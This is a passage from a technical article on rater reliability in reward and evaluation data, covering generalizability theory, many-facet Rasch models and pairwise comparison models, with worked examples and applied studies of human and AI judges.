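So far the two raters have stood for a much larger group. The theory calls such a facet random. A facet is fixed if its levels in the study are the only ones that matter. Brennan gives the example of pupils who each write three essays for two raters. If the three prompts are a sample from many possible prompts, the generalizability coefficient is 0.74. If every future test will use the same three prompts, the same data give 0.88, because a pupil's strength on one of those prompts is then part of what the test is meant to measure. The higher figure applies only to those three prompts. At least one facet must be random, since the error would be zero by definition if every facet were fixed.

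Treating raters as fixed or as a sample from a larger population can change a study's conclusion. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, had three Bangla speakers rate emoji summaries of 290 sentences by eight language models, for a total of 6,960 ratings. The usual analysis, which treats the three raters as fixed, found statistically significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. Treating the raters as a sample of Bangla speakers left no significant differences. The raters disagreed about which models were better, and removing one rater changed the winner in two cases out of three.

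A developer who wants to please millions of users should treat raters as random. But the results generalize only to raters like those in the study, and contractors who passed a screening test are hardly a random sample of users. Other facets have too few possible levels to be treated as random samples. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats essay prompts and individual raters as random but the type of rater, human or AI, as fixed. Feedback type in reward data is similarly a fixed facet, since there are only a handful of formats.

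### Adding occasions

If every rater scores every response on several occasions, the model gains four terms:

X<sub>iro</sub> = μ + ν<sub>i</sub> + ν<sub>r</sub> + ν<sub>o</sub> + ν<sub>ir</sub> + ν<sub>io</sub> + ν<sub>ro</sub> + ν<sub>iro,e</sub>.

The four invented raters, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, provide such a dataset. Each scored a short and a long answer about South Africa's president on Monday and again on Friday. The table explains each component and gives its estimate from their 16 scores.

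| Component | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(i), response | How much the answers differ in universe score | −0.33 |
| σ²(r), rater | How much raters differ in severity, like Ben and Ana | 1.58 |
| σ²(o), occasion | Whether all scores are higher on some days than on others | 0.00 |
| σ²(ir), response × rater | Steady personal taste, like Carla's dislike of the caveat | 1.33 |
| σ²(io), response × occasion | Shifts that everyone shares in how the answers compare, as when a change of president on Wednesday makes the caveat look wise by Friday | 0.00 |
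| σ²(ro), rater × occasion | A rater's good and bad days, such as a tired rater marking everything down | −0.50 |
| σ²(iro,e), residual | Everything else, including Dev's change of mind | 1.00 |

Without Friday's scores, we couldn't separate taste from inconsistency. Ana and Dev gave identical scores on Monday, so we couldn't tell from Monday alone which of them is consistent. Analyzing only Monday's scores would give a single residual of 2.00, which combines Carla's taste with Dev's inconsistency. Adding raters or responses doesn't solve this if each rater scores each response only once.

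Using a single occasion also mixes the response × occasion component into the response component, so the labels look more reliable than they are. The NCME slides call this "the problem of one", and it affects any facet with only one level in the study.

Separating these components matters because averaging affects them differently. When n<sub>r</sub> raters each score a response on n<sub>o</sub> occasions, the relative error variance is

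σ²(δ) = σ²(ir) / n<sub>r</sub> + σ²(io) / n<sub>o</sub> + σ²(iro,e) / (n<sub>r</sub> n<sub>o</sub>).

Adding occasions reduces the last two terms but not the first. A G study estimates the variance components, and a D study uses formulas like this one to compare ways of collecting labels. Absolute error also includes σ²(r) / n<sub>r</sub>, σ²(o) / n<sub>o</sub> and σ²(ro) / (n<sub>r</sub> n<sub>o</sub>).

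The residual is still a mixture. Dev may have had a reason to prefer the short answer on Friday, or he may have clicked the wrong number. To separate these, he would have to score each answer several times in one sitting without remembering his earlier scores. Repetition is easier with AI judges, but it can still go wrong. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, ran every AI judgement three times and at first found that 99.8 percent of the repeats were identical to the character, because the service that connected him to the models was storing answers and sending them back. If he had missed this, he would have concluded that the judges never contradict themselves.

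### Negative estimates

Two of the estimates in the table are negative, although no variance can be. They come from subtraction. The response component, for instance, is

[MS(i) − MS(ir) − MS(io) + MS(iro,e)] / (n<sub>r</sub> n<sub>o</sub>) = (1.00 − 3.67 − 1.00 + 1.00) / 8 = −0.33.

The two answers have nearly equal averages, 7.0 and 7.5, although the raters disagree strongly about which is better. Disagreement that large would normally push the averages further apart by chance, even if the universe scores were equal. Here the averages are closer than that, so the subtraction gives a negative result.

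Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, a review of work on the theory from 1973 to 1980, attribute negative estimates to either chance in a small sample or a wrong model. The response component's negative estimate looks like chance, but the rater × occasion estimate of −0.50 may come from a wrong model. Dev swapped a 7 and a 9 between occasions, so his average stayed at exactly 8. If he is ranking the answers, and so always gives one 7 and one 9, his two scores on a given day are not independent, which violates the model's assumption.

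The usual remedy is to replace negative estimates with zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, does this, and so does AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026), a software tool for AI evaluation data. Cronbach's version also uses the zero in the equations for other components, which here lowers the rater component from 1.58 to 1.33. Either way, estimates that can err upward but not below zero will be too high on average. Bayesian methods rule out negative values from the start, but they require assuming a plausible range for each variance.

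### Incomplete data

Reward data rarely form a complete grid, and exam boards have the same problem. *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory* (Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues, 2020) describes British marking data in which raters overlap in irregular pairs, so the design is neither crossed nor nested. The mean-square formulas above don't apply to such incomplete data, and the AIMS Foundations tool stops with an error if any rater has missed an item.

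Charles Henderson, who studied dairy cattle, published several solutions in 1953. *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses* (Smith and Kline, 2025) works through his Method 1 using his butterfat records from 57 cows in four herds. We can apply it to the earlier example by supposing that rater 2 never scored response C.

For each response, add up its scores, square the sum and divide by the number of scores. The results are 98 for A, 50 for B and 9 for C, or 157 in total. Doing the same for the two raters gives 145.83, and treating all five scores as one group gives 145.80. Simply squaring each score and adding up the squares gives 159. Now subtract 145.80 from each of the other totals. The long-run average of each difference is a known mixture of the three components, with weights that depend only on who scored what:

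- 11.20 = 3.2 σ²(i) + 0.4 σ²(r) + 2 σ²(ir,e)
- 0.03 = 0.2 σ²(i) + 2.4 σ²(r) + σ²(ir,e)
- 13.20 = 3.2 σ²(i) + 2.4 σ²(r) + 4 σ²(ir,e)

The three equations have three unknowns and one solution. It appears below next to the estimates from the full grid and from Henderson's Method 3, which estimates each facet's effect after adjusting for the other facet.

| | Response | Rater | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
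| All six scores | 6.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Five scores, Method 1 | 2.36 | −1.03 | 2.03 |
| Five scores, Method 3 | 3.39 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With one score missing, rater 2 now averages 5.50 and rater 1 averages 5.33, so rater 2 looks slightly more generous despite never having scored a response higher than rater 1 did. Method 1 uses these raw averages. Method 3 handles the missing score better because it compares the raters on A and B, which both of them scored. The two methods give the same estimates on complete data, and both are right on average over many datasets, but they can differ widely on any one incomplete dataset. Smith and Kline quote Brennan's view that there is no clear basis for deciding which estimator is best. Method 1 also treats every facet as random, so its results are biased if a facet is fixed.

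Many analysts now use restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the variance components that make the observed pattern of scores most probable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies it to labels from AI judges. In R, the model for responses and raters takes one line, `score ~ (1|response) + (1|rater)`, and it runs even if some raters didn't score some responses. When the grid is complete and the mean squares give no negative estimates, REML gives the same estimates as the mean squares.

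### Yes-or-no labels

Many reward labels have only two values, such as thumbs up and thumbs down. We can code them as 1 and 0 and compute mean squares, but this calculation assumes that the residual variance is the same for every response. That assumption is badly wrong when some responses are nearly always approved. If 50 percent of raters like a response, the variance of its labels is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 95 percent like it, the variance is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05.

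A mixed logistic model puts the facets on the scale of log-odds instead:

log [P / (1 − P)] = μ + ν<sub>i</sub> + ν<sub>r</sub>,

where P is the probability of a thumbs up. We can picture a hidden score, equal to the right-hand side plus random error, with the rater giving a thumbs up whenever it is above zero. For the formula to hold, the error must follow a logistic distribution, whose variance is π²/3, or about 3.29. So the residual is no longer estimated. If the response component is also 3.29, then Eρ² for one rater is one half. This is the reliability of the hidden score, not of the thumbs themselves.

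The fixed residual creates the same scale problem as in the Boltzmann model. Setting the error variance to 3.29 amounts to setting β to 1, so any change in rater consistency alters the other variance estimates instead. If every rater's β fell by half, all the log-odds would shrink by half and the estimated response component would fall to a quarter of its value, even though the responses had not changed. The model also gives each rater a separate severity but assumes a single β for all of them, so it separates only part of the noise.

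Hardy and colleagues used a larger model of this kind, with terms for tasks, models, scaffolds and their interactions. Most combinations were missing, so they stabilized the estimates with Bayesian assumptions about the likely size of each component. They warn that such assumptions can't replace overlap. If one group of raters scored only coding answers and another only medical answers, software will still estimate each rater's severity, but the comparison between the groups will come from the assumptions, not the labels.

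### How precise the components are

Shavelson and Webb call estimated variance components the "Achilles heel" of the theory. The difficulty is easiest to see with rater severity. Suppose we knew the exact severity of each of n raters, and that severity follows a normal distribution in the wider population. The sample variance s² would still differ from the population variance σ², because another n raters would have been harsher or milder. The quantity (n − 1) s² / σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives these 95 percent intervals for σ²:

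| Raters | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 × s² | about 1,000 × s² |
| 4 | 0.3 × s² | 14 × s² |
| 12 | 0.5 × s² | 2.9 × s² |
| 50 | 0.7 × s² | 1.6 × s² |

A sample variance of 1 among four raters is thus compatible with a population variance of 0.3, which would make severity a minor source of noise, and with one of 14, which on a ten-point scale would far exceed all the other sources. More labels from the same four people would not narrow this range, because the table is already calculated as if we knew their severity exactly. Reward datasets often have many thousands of labels from a small staff. With the 15 people who rated news summaries for OpenAI, the interval would run from 0.5 to 2.5 times the estimate.

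Real estimates are less precise than this, because they come from subtracting one uncertain mean square from another. Shavelson and Webb give an approximate formula for the variance of an estimated component:

Var(σ̂²) ≈ (1 / c²) Σ 2 MS² / df,

where the sum runs over the mean squares used, df is the degrees of freedom of each, and c is the number that the subtraction was divided by. For the rater component in the six-score example, c is 3, and the formula gives

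(1/9) × (2 × 2.67² / 1 + 2 × 0.67² / 2) = 1.63.

The standard error is the square root, 1.28, which is almost twice the estimate of 0.67. The response component is 6.00, with a standard error of 6.3. The coefficients of 0.90 and 0.82 are therefore calculated correctly but provide almost no evidence about any wider set of responses and raters.

Even a study with many scores can have very few levels of a facet. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* analysed 14,400 scores, but they covered only two task positions, so its estimate of how tasks differ rests on one degree of freedom. The 2025 study of automated essay scoring had seven AI raters but only two human raters, too few to estimate how much human raters vary in general.

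Variance components are estimated less precisely when few levels are sampled. Anand had only 42 AI systems as his objects of measurement, but tens of thousands of degrees of freedom for some of the errors. The interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate, whereas the smallest detectable difference between two systems, which depends only on the error components, was accurate to about 7 percent. Reward data usually have the opposite pattern, with thousands of responses and a few dozen raters, so the response component is estimated fairly precisely and the rater component is not.

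The response × rater component has more degrees of freedom, (n<sub>i</sub> − 1)(n<sub>r</sub> − 1), or 2,997 for four raters and 1,000 responses, but this count overstates how precisely the component is estimated. It treats each rater's liking for each response as independent, when people's tastes are systematic. In Sadab and Sakhawat's study, one rater's score rose by 0.33 points for every additional emoji, another's rose by 0.09, and the third's hardly changed. The formula would count hundreds of separate likings, but a large part of them reflected one rater's fondness for long strings of emojis. A different panel of three might have included no such rater, or three, and the estimated component would have changed accordingly.

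## How many-facet Rasch models adjust for individual raters

A variance component for severity shows how much raters differ in general. It doesn't identify the harsh ones or correct their scores, and many-facet Rasch models do both. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, devised the original model for test questions with right and wrong answers. In his model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. John Michael Linacre extended it in 1989 to ratings from human judges:

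log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ<sub>i</sub> − ρ<sub>r</sub> − δ<sub>c</sub> − τ<sub>k</sub>.

Here P(k) is the probability that rater r gives response i a rating of k on criterion c, such as accuracy or clarity. θ is the response's quality, ρ is the rater's severity, and δ is the criterion's difficulty, which is high if good ratings on it are rare. The threshold τ<sub>k</sub> is the extra difficulty of getting a k rather than the rating just below. Thresholds needn't be evenly spaced, so the step from "good" to "excellent" can be larger than the step from "fair" to "good".

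All these quantities are in logits, the unit of log-odds. Only the differences between them affect the probabilities, so analysts usually set the average severity and the average difficulty to zero. An adjusted score is then the score the panel's average rater would have given, so the model can't be used to detect harshness shared by the whole panel.

### A severe and a lenient rater

Suppose Ana and Ben score one answer for accuracy and clarity, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Ana gives it a 4 and a 3, and Ben gives it a 3 and a 2. Let both criteria have a difficulty of 0, let the thresholds be −1.65, 0 and 1.65, and suppose that earlier ratings put Ana's severity at −1 and Ben's at 1. (All these numbers are invented.) If the answer's quality is 1, the model predicts:

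| Rater | Quality minus severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0.1% | 5.3% | 39.1% | 55.5% | 3.5 |
| Ben | 0 | 8.1% | 41.9% | 41.9% | 8.1% | 2.5 |

For example, Ana's log-odds of giving a 4 rather than a 3 are 2 − 1.65 = 0.35, so she gives a 4 about 1.4 times as often as a 3.

We estimate quality from one rater's scores by finding the θ at which the expected average equals the actual average. Ana's average of 3.5 and Ben's average of 2.5 both give a quality of 1. If Ana and Ben had given these scores to two different answers, the model would have rated the answers equally, whereas the raw averages would have favored the one Ana scored.

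The size of the correction depends on the answer's quality. For an outstanding answer with a quality of 4, Ana's expected rating is 3.97 and Ben's is 3.78. These are close because neither rater can give more than 4. Adding a point to all of Ben's scores would therefore overcorrect the highest ones.

Four ratings are also very little evidence. Even if we treat the severities as known, the standard error of the estimated quality is 0.73 logits. This is one divided by the square root of the sum of the variances the model predicts for the ratings.

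### Linking raters through shared responses

The severities of −1 and 1 have to come from responses that both raters scored. The calculation is easiest to follow with thumbs up and thumbs down. For a response of quality θ, the odds of a thumbs up are exp(θ − ρ<sub>Ana</sub>) from Ana and exp(θ − ρ<sub>Ben</sub>) from Ben. Now take only the responses that exactly one of them likes. The odds that Ana is the one who likes it are

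exp(θ − ρ<sub>Ana</sub>) / exp(θ − ρ<sub>Ben</sub>) = exp(ρ<sub>Ben</sub> − ρ<sub>Ana</sub>).

Response quality cancels out of the comparison. If Ana is the one who approves in 88 of 100 disagreements with Ben, then Ben is log(88/12), or about 2 logits, more severe than Ana, whether the responses were mostly good or mostly bad.

If two groups of raters never score the same responses, the model can't compare the severity of the two groups. We could add one logit to the severity of every rater in the second group and one logit to the quality of every response they scored without changing the probability of any rating. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per response, but warn that this isn't enough if the responses scored by one group are never scored by anyone outside it.

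Links can also be indirect. If Ana shares some responses with Ben, and Ben shares others with Carla, we can compare Ana with Carla, although the errors of the two links add up. In the help pages for Facets, his software for fitting these models, Linacre suggests having the raters at every test center score the same videotaped performance. For reward labels, a few anchor items could link raters in the same way. Anchors would be harder to choose for programmers who judge code and doctors who judge medical advice, since both groups would have to be able to judge them.

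### Fit, and the demand that data fit the model

After estimating the severities, an analyst checks how well each rater's ratings fit the model. For each rating, the analyst squares the residual, which is the actual rating minus the expected one, and divides the result by the variance the model predicts for that rating. The average over all of the rater's ratings is called outfit. Infit is similar but gives more weight to ratings with a larger predicted variance, so one unexpected score on a clear-cut response affects it less. Both should be close to 1. Higher values indicate erratic ratings, and lower values indicate ratings that vary less around their expected values than the model predicts.

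Suppose Ana gives a 1 for accuracy to the answer in the example. Her residual is −2.5 and the predicted variance is 0.36, so this rating enters the average as about 17. If her other 49 ratings are typical, her outfit rises from 1 to about 1.3. The tutorial *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) recommends a range of 0.5 to 1.5 as a starting point and cites a narrower range, 0.7 to 1.3, for high-stakes uses.

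Niu and colleagues illustrate the statistics with five people who each judged the safety of 100 chatbot conversations. The raters' severities spanned 2.49 logits, but every rater's infit was between 0.89 and 1.16. Pairs of raters gave the same answer only 28 to 63 percent of the time. Niu and colleagues conclude that the raters applied different standards but were each internally consistent.

However, fit statistics are relative to the panel, so a good infit means only that a rater is about as consistent as the others. If all five raters became more erratic to the same degree, the estimated qualities would bunch together, as rewards do in a Boltzmann model with β fixed at 1, and the fit statistics would stay near 1.

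The analyst also can't tell from misfit alone what caused it. Carla, who always dislikes caveats, and Dev, who changes his mind, would both give surprising ratings and could have the same outfit statistic. To tell them apart, the analyst can add an interaction term for each rater's severity toward answers with caveats, or ask both raters to judge the same answers again.

Rasch's followers require the data to fit the model, as Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters*. Where most statisticians would respond to misfit by trying a more flexible model, Rasch's followers treat it as evidence of a problem with the raters, the criteria or the concept being measured. They might then retrain a rater, rewrite a criterion or merge two rating categories that people don't distinguish.

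The cancellation shown above works only if all raters respond equally strongly to quality. Suppose that Ana's log-odds of approval rise by 1 for each logit of quality and Ben's by only 0.5. For a good response with θ = 2, her log-odds are 2 and his are 1, so he looks more severe. For a bad one with θ = −2, hers are −2 and his are −1, so he looks more lenient. Which of them is more severe therefore depends on the quality of the response.

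This is a reasonable argument for fixing a test before using it, but it is less helpful to a developer who already has a million labels and can't retrain the raters. Discarding raters who don't fit the Rasch model could also remove everyone with Carla's tastes and leave a reward model that represents only the majority.

### Giving each rater a β

Generalized many-facet models drop the assumption that raters are equally consistent. Uto and Ueno published early versions in 2016 and 2020. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, extend them with a version in which

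log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = φ (θ − δ<sub>k</sub>),

where δ<sub>k</sub> collects severity, difficulty and threshold into one number. The new parameter φ is a positive slope that can differ between raters.

To see that φ is a β, add up these log-odds from the lowest rating to rating k. The result is

P(k) ∝ exp(φ [kθ − (δ<sub>1</sub> + … + δ<sub>k</sub>)]),

counting the lowest rating as k = 0. This is the Boltzmann formula. The options are the possible ratings, the expression in square brackets is the reward for choosing one of them, and φ is the inverse temperature. For Ben and the answer in the example, different slopes would give:

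| φ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |
| 1 | 8% | 42% | 42% | 8% |
| 2 | 2% | 48% | 48% | 2% |

The same parameter applies to choices between responses. Suppose Ben gives a thumbs up or down to responses A and B separately, and likes exactly one. His severity cancels out, and the odds that he likes A are exp(φ [θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>]). This is the pairwise Boltzmann model with φ in place of β.

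As with β, only ratios between raters' slopes are meaningful. Mignemi and colleagues model log φ as the sum of a criterion term and a rater term, just as log β is the sum of terms for feedback type, task and training stage.

Their model also gives each rater a separate bias toward each response, so a rater can be harsher on some responses than others. The variance of these biases can differ between raters. The model has separate parameters for Ben's severity, Carla's tastes and Dev's inconsistency. It can separate tastes from inconsistency without a second occasion if raters score several criteria, because a bias toward a response shifts all its scores together, while random slips affect them one at a time. But if Dev is in a bad mood when he reads an answer, he may mark it down on every criterion, and the model will treat the effect of his mood as a lasting taste.

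### Change over the rating sequence

In the models described so far, each rater's severity and consistency are constant, at least toward a given response. Uto also published a model in 2022 in which severity drifts over time. The dynamic model by Mignemi and colleagues adds two other kinds of change.

A rater's severity can depend on the previous response. After reading a superb answer, Ben may judge an average one as if his severity were 1.5 instead of 1. Another rater might be unaffected, or might rate the average answer more leniently because the one before it was good. The model estimates the strength and direction of this effect for each rater.

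A rater's consistency can also change with position in the sequence. Raters may become more consistent as they learn the criteria and less consistent as they tire. The model represents this change with a smooth curve and estimates its shape from the data, so it doesn't assume in advance that practice or fatigue will dominate. In Boltzmann terms, β becomes a function of how many items a rater has already judged.

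To estimate either effect, we need to know the order in which each rater saw the items. Mignemi and colleagues demonstrate the model on data from a study of smell that recorded this order. The order should also differ between raters. If everybody judges the hardest pairs last, we can't tell whether the labels became noisier because the raters got tired or because the pairs got harder.

### Comparing the two traditions

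According to Linacre's help pages, generalizability theory treats raters as "rating machines" that should all work alike and aims to reduce the variance they cause, while Facets treats them as independent experts who will disagree on details and adjusts for their differences. *Generalizability Theory and Rasch Measurement* (Linacre, 1993) shows that random variation lowers the overall reliability in generalizability theory, while Facets reports individual improbable ratings.

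Rasch models and variance components also need different data. Four raters are too few to estimate a useful variance component, but a Rasch model can measure each rater's severity precisely if all four have scored many shared responses. It can't correct the scores of a rater who has not yet been hired, but a variance component can show how far off such a rater is likely to be.

In *Conditional Standard Error of Measurement*, Huebner and Skar (2021) applied both methods to the same 2,400 ratings from Norway. Eight raters scored one expository and one narrative text by each of 25 eighth-graders on six criteria.

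| | Generalizability theory | Many-facet Rasch |
|---|---|---|
| Rater severity | 2.8% of variance | Spans 0.94 logits, with a reliability of 0.95 |
| Reliability of students' scores | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Students too close to a pass mark at the average to classify (68% confidence) | 6 | 2 |
| Standard error for student 5 | Largest of all | Smallest of all |

The 0.95 in the first row is the share of the variation in estimated severities that reflects real differences between raters. It is high because each rater gave 300 ratings, which reduced the standard error of each severity to 0.08 logits. The model therefore measured the differences between raters precisely, even though they were small compared with the differences between students.

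The two methods do conflict in the other rows. Student 5 averaged 2.96 out of 5 on the expository text and 4.13 on the narrative one. Generalizability theory computes a student's standard error from the scatter in that student's own scores, so student 5's is large. The Rasch standard error depends only on the number of ratings and the student's position on the scale, because the model specifies how much scatter to expect. The Rasch fit statistics did flag student 5 as unpredictable, but the standard error didn't reflect this.

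The Rasch analysis had a term for the difficulty of each genre but none for students being better at one genre than the other. It therefore treated a student's 96 ratings as independent, although they covered only two texts. In the generalizability analysis, this interaction between student and genre accounted for 63 percent of the error in students' average scores. The reliability of 0.89 is more believable if the goal is to know how well these students write in general. Rasch standard errors for reward labels would be too small for the same reason if a rater's scores on several criteria all depended on a single impression of the response.

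### Hate speech

In 2020, Chris Kennedy and three colleagues used a many-facet model to build a scale of hate speech. In the public version of their data, 11,143 people rated 50,070 social media comments. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from its sentiment and respectfulness to whether it called for genocide. Kennedy's team based the scale on 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 sets of answers.

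The project followed the rule that data should fit the model. Most of the questions had five answer options, but people didn't use the options as ordered steps on some of them. The researchers merged options until the steps were in order, which left only two options for each of the questions about violence, genocide and dehumanizing language.

Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the same ten questions. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from people, then estimated each model's severity. Higher ratings on this scale mean more hateful, so a "severe" rater tends to rate comments as less hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, with estimates from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Given two adjacent answer options, Llama's odds of picking the more hateful one were about three times GPT-5.4's.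 In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52).

A single severity correction for each model would not make its ratings match people's. When Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question, 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. Relative to their own average severity, all nine models labeled comments as hate speech too readily, but they generally did not label them as dehumanizing, violent or genocidal readily enough. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language, and 65 percent of people but only 22 percent of the models rated it as dehumanizing. Raising a model's severity to correct its answers about hate speech would make its answers about genocide worse.

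The models' severity also depended on the conditions. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly more severe, and all nine had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims than their general severity predicted. Each model judged each comment only once under each condition, so the study can't show how often a model's judgment of the same comment would change if the test were repeated.

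### News summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied a many-facet model to OpenAI's news summaries to see whether rater effects had changed the ranking of the systems that wrote them. The 15 raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, including people and AI models, on four seven-point scales. The model estimated each rater's severity and a separate set of thresholds for each rater, which can show who avoids the ends of the scale. Rater 10 was severe and also used the middle of the scale unusually often.

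T5, which had learned from example summaries, ranked highest among the AI systems by raw averages. After the adjustment, two systems trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

The study's design makes this explanation doubtful. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater would have lowered every system's scores. The researchers also had to fit a separate model to each source because they could not estimate a joint model, and separate fits don't automatically share a zero point. Part of the change may come from the logit scale. Many scores were at or near 7, where a small difference in points becomes a large one in logits, and one of the human-feedback systems had already risen from third to second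 among the AI systems in a model without rater terms. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept, and a joint model with properly linked sources would be a better test.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to 17 AI models' ratings of the same summaries. The two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37, which rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the three human experts and the seven largest AI models.

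They also measured how hard each summary was to judge on each criterion, using the average size of the residuals. People and AI models hardly agreed on this, with a rank correlation of 0.09 both for the full panels and for the experts and larger models. Some of this disagreement must be chance, because each human value is based on at most eight ratings, and an average of so few residuals is noisy.

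The differences between criteria are less likely to be due to chance. Cong and colleagues called a judgement hard if its average residual was above the median for that group of raters. On whether the article supported the summary's claims, 75 percent of judgements were hard for the AI models, compared with 51 percent for people. For coherence, the figures were 35 and 57 percent. All 17 AI models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so leading models might do better at checking claims against an article. For models like these, correcting severity would leave the largest errors in place, and a developer would do better to send factual checks to people.

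## What pairwise comparisons reveal about raters

Severity has a central place in both of the assessment methods, yet most reward models learn from comparisons, in which severity leaves no trace. To see why, suppose that a rater privately scores each response before choosing. Rater r's score for response i to prompt p is

X = μ + ν<sub>p</sub> + ν<sub>i</sub> + ν<sub>r</sub> + ν<sub>pr</sub> + ν<sub>ir</sub> + e.

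The prompt term ν<sub>p</sub> is low when a prompt is difficult and most responses to it are poor. The response's own quality, relative to other responses to that prompt, is ν<sub>i</sub>. The rater's general leniency is ν<sub>r</sub>, any extra leniency on this prompt is ν<sub>pr</sub>, and the rater's personal liking for this response is ν<sub>ir</sub>. The last term, e, is a passing slip. Now the rater compares responses A and B to the same prompt and picks the one with the higher score. The difference between the scores is

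X<sub>A</sub> − X<sub>B</sub> = (ν<sub>A</sub> − ν<sub>B</sub>) + (ν<sub>Ar</sub> − ν<sub>Br</sub>) + (e<sub>A</sub> − e<sub>B</sub>).

In a pairwise comparison, every term that is the same for both responses cancels out. One rater, Ben, could be three points harsher than another, Ana, in general, and a further two points harsher about medical advice, and still pick the same answers as she does.

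An advantage of comparisons is that nobody has to estimate a rater's severity or correct for it. The drawback is that two people can give identical comparisons although one likes every item and the other dislikes them all, as Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a review of statistical work on such data. A dataset of comparisons therefore doesn't show whether a prompt received two excellent answers or two terrible ones.

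Pairwise comparisons don't show how answers to different prompts compare if raters only compare responses to the same prompt, as they normally do. Cattelan gives the example of two studies of drinks, whose comparisons can be combined only if at least one drink appears in both. Each prompt is like a separate study with its own zero point, so we could add five points to the reward of every answer to one medical question without contradicting any label. A reward model still gives scores that look comparable across prompts, but their relative level comes from how the model generalizes. A developer who uses low scores to find the prompts that a chatbot handles badly is therefore relying on comparisons that the raters never made.

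Differences in how raters use a scale partly return when the label has more than two values. If raters can choose "slightly better", "much better" or "no preference", one rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Cattelan describes models in which the thresholds between these options differ from person to person.

### Taste, position and consistency

What can a comparison reveal about a rater, once severity has gone? Three things remain: the rater's taste for one response over the other, a habit of choosing whichever response comes first or second, and consistency. When A appears first, a model with all three is

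logit P = β<sub>r</sub> (d + u<sub>r</sub>) + b<sub>r</sub>.

Here P is the probability that rater r picks A, and logit P is its log-odds. The average quality gap between the responses is d, and the rater's taste, u<sub>r</sub>, is how much this rater's own gap differs from that average. Taste can vary from pair to pair, but for any one pair it averages zero across raters. The rater's consistency is β<sub>r</sub>, and b<sub>r</sub> is the rater's bias toward the response shown first, which is added when A appears first and subtracted when A appears second. Cattelan notes that statisticians use the same kind of term for home advantage in sport.

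The table applies the model to the two answers about South Africa's president, using invented numbers. A is the long answer with the caveat, and we assume it is one point better on average. Ed is a new rater who favors the first answer he reads.

| Rater | β | Taste u | Position b | Picks long answer when it is first | When it is second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Carla | 2 | −2 | 0 | 12% | 12% |
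| Dev | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 55% | 55% |
| Ed | 2 | 0 | 2 | 98% | 50% |

Ben's row would be the same as Ana's. Ed's log-odds for the long answer are 4 when it is first and 0 when it is second. The average, 2, is his preference between the answers, and half the difference, also 2, is the effect of their order on his choice.

Each term needs its own kind of data:

| Term | Data that identify it |
|---|---|
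| Average gap d | Labels from several raters on the same pair |
| Taste u | Repeated labels from the same raters on the same pair |
| Position b | Both orders of a pair, or random order over many pairs |
| Consistency β | Repeats on many pairs that the raters share |

Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order can make a rater look more reliable than she is. A rater who clicks the first answer 95 percent of the time without reading will agree with herself on about 90 percent of these repeats, and her habit will show only if the order changes. But if every repeat reverses the order, she will look like an inconsistent rater, because both will contradict themselves. Some repeats should therefore keep the order and others should reverse it.

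Distinguishing a rater's β from their taste requires several pairs because β multiplies the log-odds on every pair. Suppose Ana's log-odds on four pairs are 1, 2, −1 and 3. A rater with log-odds of 2, 4, −2 and 6 looks twice as consistent as Ana. A rater with 1, 2, −1 and −3 looks as consistent as Ana but has the opposite preference on the last pair.

Some differences in raters' preferences can be explained by traits we can measure. In Cattelan's main example, 303 students in Vienna compared six foreign universities two at a time. For a student with good English whose main subject isn't management, the fitted model puts the probability of preferring London to Paris at 78 percent, or 55 percent if the student also has good French. A student's age can't enter the model on its own, because it would add the same amount to both universities' scores and cancel out. Age matters only if older students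 like particular universities more.

Comparisons also don't reveal which of two responses people disagree about. Cattelan illustrates this with two possible populations judging three items. In the first, tastes for each item have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. In the second, the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, and some of the tastes are correlated. For any two items, the difference in taste has a variance of 2 in both populations, so the two populations' comparisons look the same. Ratings could show that people in the second population disagree most about the second item.

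### Two groups that give the same labels

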